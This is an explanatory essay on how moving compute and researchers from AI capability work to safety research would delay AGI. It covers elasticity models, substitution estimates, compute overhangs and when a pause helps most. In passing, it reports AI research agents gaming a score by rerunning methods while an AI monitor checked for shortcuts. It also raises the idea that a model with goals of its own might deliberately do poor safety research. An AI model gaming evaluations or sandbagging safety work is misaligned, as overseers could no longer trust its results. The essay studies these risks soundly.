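A longer takeoff gives the delay more time to build up, but only towards the six-month maximum. Forecasts that Gan cites put the median length of takeoff between 9 and 18 months, but it could be much longer. In December 2025, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 60 percent chance that getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, a later endpoint than Gan's, would take less than three years, which leaves a 40 percent chance of three years or more.

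The assumption about compute growth is probably more important, because it sets the maximum delay. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, four times the $1.39 billion of a year earlier, so its spending doubled about every six months. Gan calls this a fast case, since Anthropic was among the fastest-growing labs and spending isn't the same as chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that new computing capacity worldwide was doubling every nine months as of October 2026. At that rate, halving the research share would delay the lab by 4.9 months, and the maximum delay would be nine months. If growth stopped, the delay would have no maximum.

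Gan also assumes that a lab's compute grows at the same rate whatever it does with its research. A slower lab might have worse products, earn less and buy fewer chips, which would make the delay longer. Over 18 months this effect may be small, because labs order most of their compute well in advance.

All of these numbers follow from the assumptions in Gan's November 2026 working paper and aren't forecasts. He assumes the main inputs, listing the elasticity of 0.5 and the six-month doubling time among his "illustrative parameters". The 18-month takeoff period comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it as an example and stressed that it was highly uncertain about takeoff speeds. Gan discloses that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, though the formula for the delay is simple enough to check by hand.

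### What evidence is there for the elasticity?

The most direct way to measure ε would be for a lab to cut the compute of randomly chosen research teams and compare their progress with that of the other teams. No lab appears to have published such an experiment. The existing evidence comes from people's judgments and historical data, and neither gives a precise value.

The judgments come largely from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the Automated Coder. The model combines coding labour and experiment compute into a measure of how many useful experiments a lab can run. It then multiplies that measure by "research taste", meaning how good the lab is at choosing experiments and learning from them.

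By default, the model raises experiment compute to the power 0.65 before combining it with labour. If coding labour were so plentiful that only compute limited the lab, halving experiment compute would cut experiment output by about 36 percent. The loss is smaller when labour is also scarce. Survey answers that the group used for its earlier forecast, *AI 2027*, imply an overall elasticity of about 0.43.

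Gan's value of 0.5 lies between 0.43 and 0.65, so it seems a reasonable guess. But the agreement isn't strong evidence, because these figures depend heavily on what a few people expect to happen in situations they haven't seen. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's parameters come from data and that "the rest are intuitive guesses".

Assuming that ε stays constant is also partly a convenience. METR (2026), in a note on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, describes the AI Futures Project's treatment of labour and compute as similar to a Cobb-Douglas function. This standard economic formula raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. Under such a formula, a 10 percent cut in compute has the same proportional effect on a lab with a million chips as on a lab with a thousand, which may well not be true of real labs.

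Whitfill and Wu tested part of this assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from four leading AI firms between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily research compute and labour can replace each other. Their estimate depended on what kind of experiments labs need. If progress requires experiments at the scale of the largest current models, they estimated that compute and labour are strong complements, so extra labour is of little use without extra compute.

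That result doesn't give a value for ε, but it suggests that ε could vary widely. When two inputs are strong complements, the scarcer one limits output. A lab that is short of chips but has plenty of researchers would lose almost half its progress if it halved its compute, so ε would be close to 1. A lab with more chips than its researchers can use would lose very little, so ε would be close to 0. Whitfill and Wu caution that their data on compute and wages are limited, and they hope to run randomised trials.

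It is also hard to tell from historical data whether compute, staff or knowledge caused labs' progress, because all three have grown together. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that researchers may credit better software with gains that were possible only because compute was rising. Its example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when a lab trains with a lot of compute but relatively small ones when it trains with little.

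Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that a single improvement whose benefit grows with scale can look like a steady stream of new ideas. Suppose a new method is twice as efficient as the old one in a small training run, and ten times as efficient in a run a thousand times larger. As labs scale up, measured efficiency keeps rising even if nobody invents anything else.

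If this explains much of past progress, compute has probably mattered more than estimates of software progress suggest, and a lab that cut its compute would lose more than those estimates imply. But some ideas help at every scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates these "compute-independent" advances from compute-dependent ones and tests the distinction by training small language models at two sizes. A lab with fewer chips would still get the full benefit of compute-independent advances if it could find them.

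### Experiments that need a minimum scale

In Gan's equation, a lab can reduce its research compute smoothly. In practice, researchers learn little from some experiments unless they run them at large scale. In a guest post for Epoch AI, Josephson argues that the most important algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so the lab eventually has to test it at scale.

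Suppose a lab has 100,000 research chips and a crucial training run needs 60,000 of them for three months, leaving 40,000 for other experiments. If the lab loses half its chips, the run takes at least 3.6 months on all 50,000 that remain, and every other experiment has to wait. Gan's formula predicts a 29 percent slowdown, but the lab could slow down noticeably more than that for a while.

How long this lasts depends on how fast compute grows. If the lab's chips double every six months, it will have 60,000 research chips again in about seven weeks. More generally, the six-month maximum still holds when experiments have a minimum size. Six months later, the lab has every chip it would have had at full speed, so it can run any experiment it could have run then. The maximum would not hold if the required size depended on rivals, for example if customers would only buy models as large as theirs.

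Labs may also find ways to learn from smaller experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists several, including better extrapolation from small runs and a shift towards research that needs less compute. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* made similar suggestions, such as catching subtle bugs before an experiment starts, stopping unpromising experiments early, and working on scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks).

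The researchers were discussing a future with abundant AI labour, but a lab that had just lost half its chips would have good reason to try the same things. If those things worked, ε would be lower than the lab's past experience suggested.

### Can a lab cut its least useful work first?

A lab can limit the harm from a compute cut by dropping its least useful projects first, but an elasticity of 1/2 already allows for much of this. Suppose ten projects use equal amounts of compute and, added from most to least useful, have a combined value that grows with the square root of their number. The best project then provides 32 percent of the total value, the best five provide 71 percent, and the worst provides only 5 percent. Dropping the five worst reduces progress by 29 percent, which matches Gan's figure for halving compute.

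If a lab chose which projects to cut at random, halving the number of projects would halve its progress on average. So the elasticity ε depends partly on how well the lab can predict which research will succeed. If it can predict this very well and its projects differ greatly in value, ε could be below 1/2. If its most valuable results tend to come from experiments that looked unpromising, ε should be closer to 1.

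What a lab cuts first also affects when it slows down. Exploratory work is an obvious choice, because it is less likely than the next training run to improve the next product. A lab that cut it might see no slowdown for a year and then run short of new ideas. Gan's model can't show this lag, because research compute in the model produces progress immediately.

### Training runs and experiments

Gan's research share also combines compute for training and compute for experiments, which can affect progress differently. The AI Futures Model separates the two. In it, a model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by software efficiency, which is how much capability the lab's methods get from each unit of compute. Experiments improve software efficiency over time.

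When a lab cuts the compute for experiments, its methods improve more slowly and the delay builds up gradually, as in Gan's model. Halving the compute for a training run has an immediate effect because the resulting model is weaker. Suppose training compute and software efficiency together grow tenfold a year. Halving the training compute sets the lab back by about 3.6 months at once, even if its methods keep improving at the old rate.

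A lab that gives up compute could take most of the cut from experiments or from training runs. Its next model would show little effect if it cut experiments, while its methods would keep improving if it cut training runs instead. Two labs that gave up the same number of chips might therefore look quite different a few months later.

### Before AI does the research

Gan's model starts when the Automated Coder arrives. No lab has announced one, and median estimates within the AI Futures Project for its arrival range from 2027 to 2030. If a lab cut its research compute today, much of the effect could therefore come before the period Gan models.

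The elasticity is probably lower in this earlier period, because a lab that gives up chips keeps its human researchers. Once AI does the research, the lab loses some of its researchers as well as some of its experiments, since both run on chips. If a fivefold cut in compute slowed progress by a factor of 2 while people do most of the research, and by a factor of 3.5 once AI does all of it, the elasticities would be 0.43 and 0.78. Over an 18-month period, Gan's formula would then give delays of 3.8 and 5.0 months for halving the research share.

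The AI Futures Model has a similar pattern. As coding becomes automated, further coding improvements matter less and less because the lab doesn't have enough compute for its experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also identifies experiment compute as a possible bottleneck if it and the models' capabilities are strong complements. In either case, a chip would matter more late in the process than it does today. But a chip could also matter less, since a lab with vast amounts of AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer experiments. The AI Futures Model leaves this out, but one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters expects that it might speed up the takeoff.

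According to the AI Futures Project, a cut that starts before the Automated Coder delays that milestone but lengthens the takeoff by less than a later cut would. One reason is that the lab has more chips by the time the takeoff begins. If halving the research share delayed the Automated Coder by a full six months, the lab would start the takeoff with as much research compute as it would have had without the cut, and the takeoff would last the usual 18 months.

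If compute keeps doubling every six months, a lab that halved its research share years in advance would reach the endpoint at most six months late. That is only about two months later than if it had waited until the Automated Coder arrived to make the cut.

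## Is moving researchers different from moving compute?

Gan's equation for the pace of capability has no separate term for staff, which makes sense when AI does the research. Today people still choose the experiments and interpret the results, so a lab that wants more safety research can move people, chips or both. How much this slows capability research depends on how well the remaining people and chips can make up for those that were moved.

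A team that loses half its chips can plan its experiments more carefully or run smaller ones, while a team short of people can use its chips to try hundreds of settings automatically, with less thought about which are likely to work. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising lab raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. If σ is 0, the lab needs researchers and compute in fixed proportions, as a bus company needs drivers and buses. If σ is below 1, the two are complements, so a shortage of one sharply limits what the other can do. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes.

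### Halving the staff and keeping the chips

Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula in which σ stays constant:

*R* = [γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

- *R* is research output.
- *K* is research compute.
- *L* is the number of researchers.
- γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1.

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ), the Cobb-Douglas function.

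Suppose the two weights are equal and a lab starts with *K* and *L* both at 1, so output is also 1. If σ is 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1. Halving the researchers gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2, or 1.5, inside the brackets, and raising that to the power −1 gives 0.67. The lab has lost half its capability researchers and a third of its output. Other cases work the same way:

| What capability research keeps | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
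|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of researchers, all compute | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 50% of researchers, all compute | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 10% of researchers, all compute | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 50% of researchers, 50% of compute | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

σ hardly matters when a lab moves a small share of its people. It becomes important when the lab moves most of them, because the remaining researchers then have far more chips than they can use well.

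Halving both researchers and chips halves output whatever σ is. If σ is 0.5, a lab that has already moved half its researchers loses only another 17 percentage points of output by moving half its chips too, because it had too few people left to make good use of all its chips. If σ is 2, it loses another 23 points.

These figures describe research output, and progress may fall by less because parallel projects overlap. Whitfill and Wu allow for this by raising *R* to a power of 1 or less. If the power is 0.5, halving both inputs slows progress to 71 percent of its old pace.

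Equal weights are only a convenient assumption. In theory, a lab that minimizes its costs will spend on each input in proportion to its weight. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one third on staff and σ at 1, halving researchers leaves 79 percent of output and halving compute leaves 63 percent. Having 10 percent more staff raises output by about 3 percent.

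Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who thought ten times the compute would make the programme about five times faster. That implies an exponent of 0.7 on compute, close to the two thirds in the example, but it is one person's rough guess. The magazine argues that labs have enough researchers but too little compute for experiments. If so, moving a tenth of the capability staff slows a lab less than moving a tenth of its research chips.

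### Why the estimates of σ disagree

Whitfill and Wu infer σ from what labs bought as prices changed. Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Over the period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs used far more of it per employee. This looks like substitution, and their baseline estimate of σ is 2.58.

The second estimate measures compute by the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models, rather than the number of chips. Chips became cheaper, but the largest models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on experiments instead of relying more on people, who had become relatively cheaper. This looks like strong complementarity, and the estimated σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically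 indistinguishable from zero.

With equal weights, halving the researchers would leave 73 percent of output under the first estimate and 50 percent if σ is zero. Which figure is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and there isn't enough data to tell.

The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. An error of the same proportion every year would not bias the estimates, but a ratio that changed over time could bias both. The second estimate is especially vulnerable because one of the two inputs under study is the number of frontier experiments a lab could run, and a fixed ratio means that this number never changed, as they acknowledge in a footnote.

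The ratio itself is also in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that OpenAI spent 90 percent of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. That ratio of nine to one is far above the one to three that Whitfill and Wu assumed, though the two figures may define research differently.

Whitfill and Wu reran both versions with different samples and price measures. The first gave estimates from 0.89 to 2.77, so one check was slightly on the side of complements. The second gave estimates from −0.77 to 0.13, which looks more stable, though the fixed ratio may partly explain that.

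Later work hasn't resolved the disagreement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with others, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a σ of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but takes this value from an existing Epoch AI model. Its σ also describes a slightly different substitution, between human researchers and the compute that runs AI researchers.

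Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that labour and compute probably substitute for each other more easily in AI research than economists have found inputs do in other fields. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, conclude that the data behind the whole debate are less reliable than most people realise and that experiments would help most.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes a cheaper option, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. In the formula above, the answer for doubling both would show how much duplication slows progress, and the other two answers would then give σ and the weights. The answers would still be opinions, but they would come from people who make decisions about staff and compute.

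### What a headcount leaves out

The formula treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak ones can replace any strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Suppose a lab has 100 capability researchers, and ten of them do half of the useful work. Moving those ten to safety halves the labour input to capability research and, with equal weights and σ at 1, cuts its output by 29 percent. Moving ten of the other 90 cuts output by about 3 percent. The lab could announce either move as a transfer of ten researchers. It would have a commercial reason to keep its best researchers on capability work, so voluntary transfers probably slow capability research less than one would expect from the headcount.

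A lab can also replace the people it moves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. At 2.3 times a year, roughly OpenAI's rate, a lab that moved half its capability researchers would be back to its original number in ten months. It would still be ten months behind its original hiring schedule unless it hired faster than planned. Replacing a tenth of the researchers would take about six weeks.

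Persuading a capability researcher to switch to safety gives the safety team all of that person's work, but the lab can hire a replacement. Its capability research slows only by the difference in output between the two people, plus the work lost while the job is vacant. New hires also take time to learn a lab's code and methods, and the best researchers are hard to replace at any price.

A lab that moves a capability researcher to safety may not get that person's full value at first. An engineer who keeps large training runs from crashing could probably help a safety team train models within days, but might need months to become useful in interpretability. During those months, the lab goes without the engineer's capability work and gets only a beginner's work on safety. Chips need no retraining, so compute is easier to move quickly.

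Safety researchers also need compute, as OpenAI's superalignment team found. Suppose a lab has 900 capability researchers with 90,000 chips and 100 safety researchers with 10,000. It moves 100 capability researchers to safety but no chips. With equal weights on researchers and compute and σ at 1, safety output rises by 41 percent and capability output falls by 6 percent. If the researchers bring 10,000 chips with them, safety output doubles and capability output falls by 11 percent. Moving both gives the lab more safety research per unit of capability research lost.

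### Moving people from safety to capability

Moving researchers from safety to capability usually lowers safety output by a larger percentage than it raises capability output, because safety teams are small. If the same lab moves 50 of its 100 safety researchers into capability work and leaves their chips with the safety team, its capability staff grows by about 6 percent and its capability output by just under 3 percent, while its safety output falls by 29 percent.

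Complementarity also limits how much a lab can gain by adding people. If σ is 0.5 and the weights are equal, doubling the number of capability researchers without adding compute raises output by a third, and even an unlimited number could only double it. A lab that is short of chips therefore has little reason to move safety staff to capability research, though it might well want the safety team's compute.

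Some safety researchers are experts in training methods that capability teams also use, so moving one of them could matter much more than average. Others took the job because they care about safety and might leave, perhaps for a rival, rather than switch to capability research.

### When the staff runs on chips

Once AI agents do the research, moving a thousand of them from capability research to safety research means giving them different instructions. The lab doesn't need to recruit or retrain them, copies of the same model are equally able, and the lab can reverse the move the same day.

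A cut in research compute then reduces both inputs. In the earlier table, output falls to about 0.7 when the lab halves one input and to 0.5 when it halves both, so the effect of halving compute moves from the first figure towards the second. The lab can limit the loss by dividing its compute differently, for example by running fewer agents and keeping more chips for experiments.

Human staff may become more important before they become less so. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, AI can do a share α of research tasks and people must do the rest. However much AI labour the lab has, its research capacity can't exceed

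*L* × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)).

With σ at 0.61 and half the tasks automated, the limit is about six times what the human staff could do alone. It is proportional to *L*, so a lab that moved half its people to safety would halve the limit. When AI labour is abundant but can't do everything, the few people who handle the remaining tasks limit total output, so moving them reduces it substantially.

Moving researchers has less effect near full automation. If a lab has 30 times as much AI labour as human labour and AI can do at least 97 percent of the tasks, the model adds the two kinds of labour. With σ at 0.61, moving half the people would then reduce research capacity by less than 3 percent.

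More agents don't bring proportionally more progress. A July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, argues that even millions of virtual researchers may be limited by how well a lab can divide and coordinate their work and combine the results.

### Can AI agents do safety research?

The best evidence so far comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner done in Anthropic's Fellows Program. They gave AI agents ten known failures to fix in small models of two to seven billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

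For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. Other agents surveyed the existing research and wrote a shared summary.
2. Each agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also an AI model, checked the code for shortcuts such as training on test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
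4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety tests and rejected methods that clearly damaged its general abilities.
6. The agents shared their scores and code, then tried again.

The top method for each failure also improved the model on a safety test the agents had never seen. The methods the agents selected kept working on models up to 4.7 times the size. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20 percent for human researchers.

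The human figure comes from 28 researchers with technical safety experience, who each had up to eight hours to propose methods. On all seven failures the researchers covered, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

The comparison favours the agents because they could test and improve their ideas, while the humans submitted theirs and never saw a result. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find.

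The check on general abilities was also loose. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten reported models, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, but these drops passed the check because the test was too small to distinguish them from chance. Some of the safety gains may therefore have come with a larger loss of capability than the study's headline suggests.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a better score by chance. None of the methods the study reports came from these attempts, but the agents that cheated weren't trying hard to hide it.

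An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Running five agents for 48 hours costs $960, excluding training and checking. At that price, a lab could greatly expand this kind of safety research without taking anyone off capability work. The effect on when AGI arrives would then come almost entirely from the chips used for the research.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to a lab's real work, in which they gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the early version's score on a simulated safety audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This was a single early test, and Sonnet could only create training data, not invent new training methods.

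Agents had already done well on a less routine problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic says they outperformed human researchers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that two people working for a week recovered 23 percent on the study's measure. It also reports that in an internal test of research judgment, Claude's choice of next step matched the human's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026.

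### Will AI automate safety or capability research first?

If agents become good at capability research before safety research, a lab that gives both the same compute will get faster capability progress without a similar gain in safety. The main reason to expect this order is that safety progress is harder to measure. An agent can find out within hours whether a training method is cheaper or a model scores higher, but nobody has a good way to score whether a theory of alignment is right. Labs also have stronger commercial reasons to automate capability research. And a model with goals of its own might deliberately do poor safety research, but would have no such reason to hold back on capability research.

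On the other hand, much safety research needs relatively little compute, so cheap AI labour should achieve more there. Testing may also slow capability research as models improve, because a lab may have to let a new model work for about a week to find out whether it is better at week-long jobs. Safety researchers can still learn from short experiments on small models, as in the August study.

Chen and colleagues doubt that this advantage will last. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each needed only half an hour of training, but more serious failures may appear only when a model has worked on its own for days. They think alignment could then improve more slowly than capability. Their success was also limited to failures that people already knew how to measure. If the argument about feedback is right, work on those failures would be automated first.

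If Soni's reading of Anthropic's 12 percent figure is right, safety already makes up a larger share of the company's agent use than of its research as a whole. Agents could be better suited to safety work, or Anthropic could simply have chosen to use more of them there.

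## Does it matter where the safety compute comes from and when it is used?

In Gan's model, a lab can almost triple its safety research without delaying any capability if the compute comes from customers' share. If ten percentage points come from capability research instead, the lab finishes the takeoff period about 1.3 months later.

Gan asks which source of safety compute a regulator should prefer. The regulator wants to reduce the probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, but limits how much service customers may lose. In the baseline, the limit is 11.5 percent of the service they would have received during the 18-month takeoff, or about two months' worth. Within that limit, the lab can cut customers' share of compute from 45 to 35 percent and raise safety's from 5 to 15 percent, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent.

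The 75 percent comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, so these figures follow from assumptions and are not forecasts. Starting from 25 percent changes the level of risk but not which source of safety compute is better.

### Which source is cheaper?

Customers lose something whether the lab takes chips from serving them or from capability research. If it takes chips from serving them, they get less service now. If it takes chips from capability research, they wait longer for better models. They also wait longer for the end of the takeoff period, when the lab will release its remaining research chips to them because Gan assumes it no longer needs capability research.

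Moving a chip to safety research reduces risk more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from serving customers, because slower capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives. In the baseline, moving a percentage point of compute from capability research reduces cumulative hazard (the monthly risk of catastrophe, added up over the takeoff period) by 25 percent more than moving a point from customers.

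Whether the extra safety is worth the delay depends on what happens to the chips that capability research releases at the end:

- If customers can use all of them immediately, their share of compute jumps to 95 percent when the lab finishes. Finishing late then costs them a lot, and the lab should take the safety compute from customers.
- If customers can't use any of them, for example because the lab built them for training and they serve customers poorly, the share stays at 45 percent. Finishing late costs customers much less, and capability research is the cheaper source.

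The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5 percent after the takeoff period.

The answer also depends on how much customers value extra service. Gan assumes that four times as much service is worth twice as much to them. If its value levels off much faster than that, customers lose more from each chip taken, and taking chips from capability research causes the smaller loss even if customers could use every released chip. If its value levels off more slowly, taking chips from customers can cause the smaller loss even if they could use none of the released chips. Gan treats this as a choice about how to value services, since he has no direct estimate.

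### When research already has most of the chips

If research uses more than about 64 percent of compute, compared with 50 percent in the baseline, capability research becomes the source of safety compute that delays AGI less, even if customers could use every released chip.

One reason is that losing a percentage point of compute delays a lab less when capability research has a larger share. The other is that customers then start with less compute (30 percent if capability research has 65 percent), and in Gan's model each chip taken from them hurts more than the last.

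Gan applies this to Anthropic, whose accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. He concludes from those figures that extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users, internal use and safety research. Tom's Hardware estimated that at least 66 percent went to training, research and internal use, so capability research alone could be above or below the 64 percent threshold.

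A lab may prefer to take safety compute from a different source than a regulator would choose. Anthropic's customers want more compute than they get, so Gan infers that the company values a chip used for research more than the revenue it could earn by using that chip to serve customers. If so, Anthropic would probably take extra safety compute from customers if left to itself, which would not change when it reaches new capabilities. Its transfer of 150 engineers from product work fits this pattern.

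### What if customers pay for the next chips?

A lab that serves fewer customers has less revenue to buy chips, so it may have less compute next year, which would slow its capability research after all. Gan's model leaves this effect out, because the lab's total compute grows at the same rate however many customers it turns away. He lists this omission as a limitation and says that including the effect would require modelling investment, construction times and revenue.

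The effect wouldn't need to be large to matter. Suppose the lost revenue meant that the lab's compute doubled every seven months instead of every six. With half its compute still going to capability research, the lab would finish the takeoff period about a month late. That is almost as long as the 1.3-month delay from taking ten points directly from capability research. (The seven months is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have estimated how much growth would slow.)

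The effect would probably be small at first, since labs order most of their compute well in advance. It would be larger for a lab that moves compute today and is still several years from AGI.

A lab that can't meet all its demand can also raise its prices. Gan cites estimates that when the price of using language models falls by 1 percent, people use just over 1 percent more in the short run. If the true figure were 1.1 percent, a lab that sold 22 percent less could charge about 25 percent more, and its revenue would fall by only 2 percent. It would lose more if many customers could switch to a rival, and they would have more time to switch in the long run.

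The objection means that taking compute from customers may reduce capability later, whereas this effect is zero in the model. It doesn't prove that capability research is the better source of compute, because taking compute from there can also reduce revenue by delaying the lab's next models.

The AI Futures Project proposes that labs give customers a larger share of their compute while slowing down, which would avoid much of the problem because the labs would keep earning revenue.

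### How a pause can lead to faster progress

If a lab stops capability research but keeps buying chips, it builds up a compute overhang and can make up some of the lost time afterwards. The formula in Gan's paper on risk ceilings shows how much. Suppose the lab pauses for 12 months at the start of the takeoff period:

1. Its compute doubles every six months, so after a year it has four times as many chips.
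2. It resumes capability research with its usual half of the compute. With an elasticity of 1/2, four times the chips double the pace.
3. It covers the whole takeoff in 11.2 months instead of 18.
4. It finishes in month 23.2, which is 5.2 months later than it would have without the pause.

The lab has recovered almost seven of the 12 months. If it paused for a year halfway through the capability range, in month 15.1, it would finish 10.6 months late, because its extra chips would save less time with less work left to do. A month of pause at that point therefore delays the endpoint about twice as much as a month at the start.

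To catch up, the lab also moves faster through the later levels, where most of the danger lies in Gan's scenario. After the early pause, the second half of the capability range takes 2.1 months instead of 2.9. Whether this is worse depends on why advances are dangerous. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a powerful model in use, which grows with time, from the danger of each step to a stronger model. He assumes a step is equally dangerous at any speed. On that assumption, the early pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the lab spends less time with its most dangerous models.

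Gan acknowledges that the result could reverse if rushing makes each step more dangerous, perhaps because the lab has less time for testing. The AI Futures Project worries about this mainly for international agreements, which could last long enough for a lot of unused compute to build up. It compares this compute to "dry tinder" that could cause a very fast takeoff if an agreement collapsed.

A lab doesn't have to use its overhang. After a year's pause, it could limit the compute for capability research so that progress follows its original path exactly 12 months late, and give the remaining chips to safety research and customers. But somebody would have to enforce that limit, and the temptation to speed up would grow with the number of chips.

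The lab would also catch up less if the pause cost it so much revenue that it bought fewer chips, so the revenue objection and the overhang argument partly offset each other. Extra chips help only if compute limits progress. Some people think today's chips would already be enough for AGI if someone knew how to build it. If they are right, there is already a large overhang, and a pause would add little to it.

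### Does early capability work slow the later stage?

People make a similar argument about ideas. A capability overhang is the gap between what existing models could do and what anyone has managed to get them to do. If researchers don't close the gap early, while they have few people and chips, a much richer field might later find the same improvements all at once.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback from 2017 to 2020, including against the charge that it had done more harm than good. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, quotes his view that avoiding the method would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, "slowing progress now but leading to faster and more abrupt change later".

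If this is right, moving capability researchers to safety work today delays AGI by less than the lost capability work would suggest, because their successors, or AI agents, could later make many of the same discoveries in a fraction of the time. Likewise, a lab that moves safety researchers into capability work today brings AGI forward by less than it might expect.

Conjecture replies that nobody can clearly separate closing a capability overhang from discovering new capabilities. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, is a good example. A small group of users knew about it for a few years before it became widely known, and labs then began to train models to do it. The ability in some sense already existed, but its discovery also opened a new line of research.

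Conjecture also argues that a slight increase in progress now could bring catastrophe significantly closer, because progress compounds. Compounding alone doesn't have this effect. If capability doubles every year, a one-time gain of 10 percent makes each later level arrive about seven weeks sooner, whether the gain comes early or late. An early gain does more than that only if it also speeds up the progress that follows, for instance by attracting money or leading to new ideas.

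In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one commenter guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as roughly $10 billion of extra investment in capability research, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. The reply was that people had been underestimating language models and would have realized this anyway, probably when GPT-4 appeared. GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT. On that view, the investment would have come anyway, and ChatGPT only brought it forward by a few months.

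Neither side had data, and it is unclear what data could settle the question. The overhang argument seems strongest for fairly obvious improvements, since someone would soon have found them anyway. It is weaker for an idea that few other people were close to finding, or for a product that convinces investors to build more data centres.

### When is a delay worth most?

The AI Futures Project would rather slow labs down late in the takeoff. One of its proposals would let labs use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Early on, such a model is nearly as good as the newest one, but it is much weaker once capability is rising quickly, so the rule slows a lab down most near the end.

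Gan's paper on risk ceilings tests when a lab should take a single 12-month pause, during which it moves its chips from capability research to safety. After the pause, the lab follows its original path a year late, without using its overhang. The best date for the pause depends on how much more productive safety research becomes as AI improves, and on how much of the knowledge gained from weaker models still applies to the strongest ones.

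| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Risk with an immediate pause | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

In each case, the risk without a pause is 75 percent. A threefold increase in productivity isn't enough on its own to justify waiting, because early knowledge protects every later model, while late knowledge protects only the last few. Waiting helps noticeably only if much of the early knowledge also stops working. Even then, the best time to start the pause is about halfway through the 18 months, and the gain over pausing immediately is only three percentage points.

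The disagreement depends heavily on whether methods developed on weaker models will work on much stronger ones. The evidence is thin because the August study of AI agents tested this only on small models.

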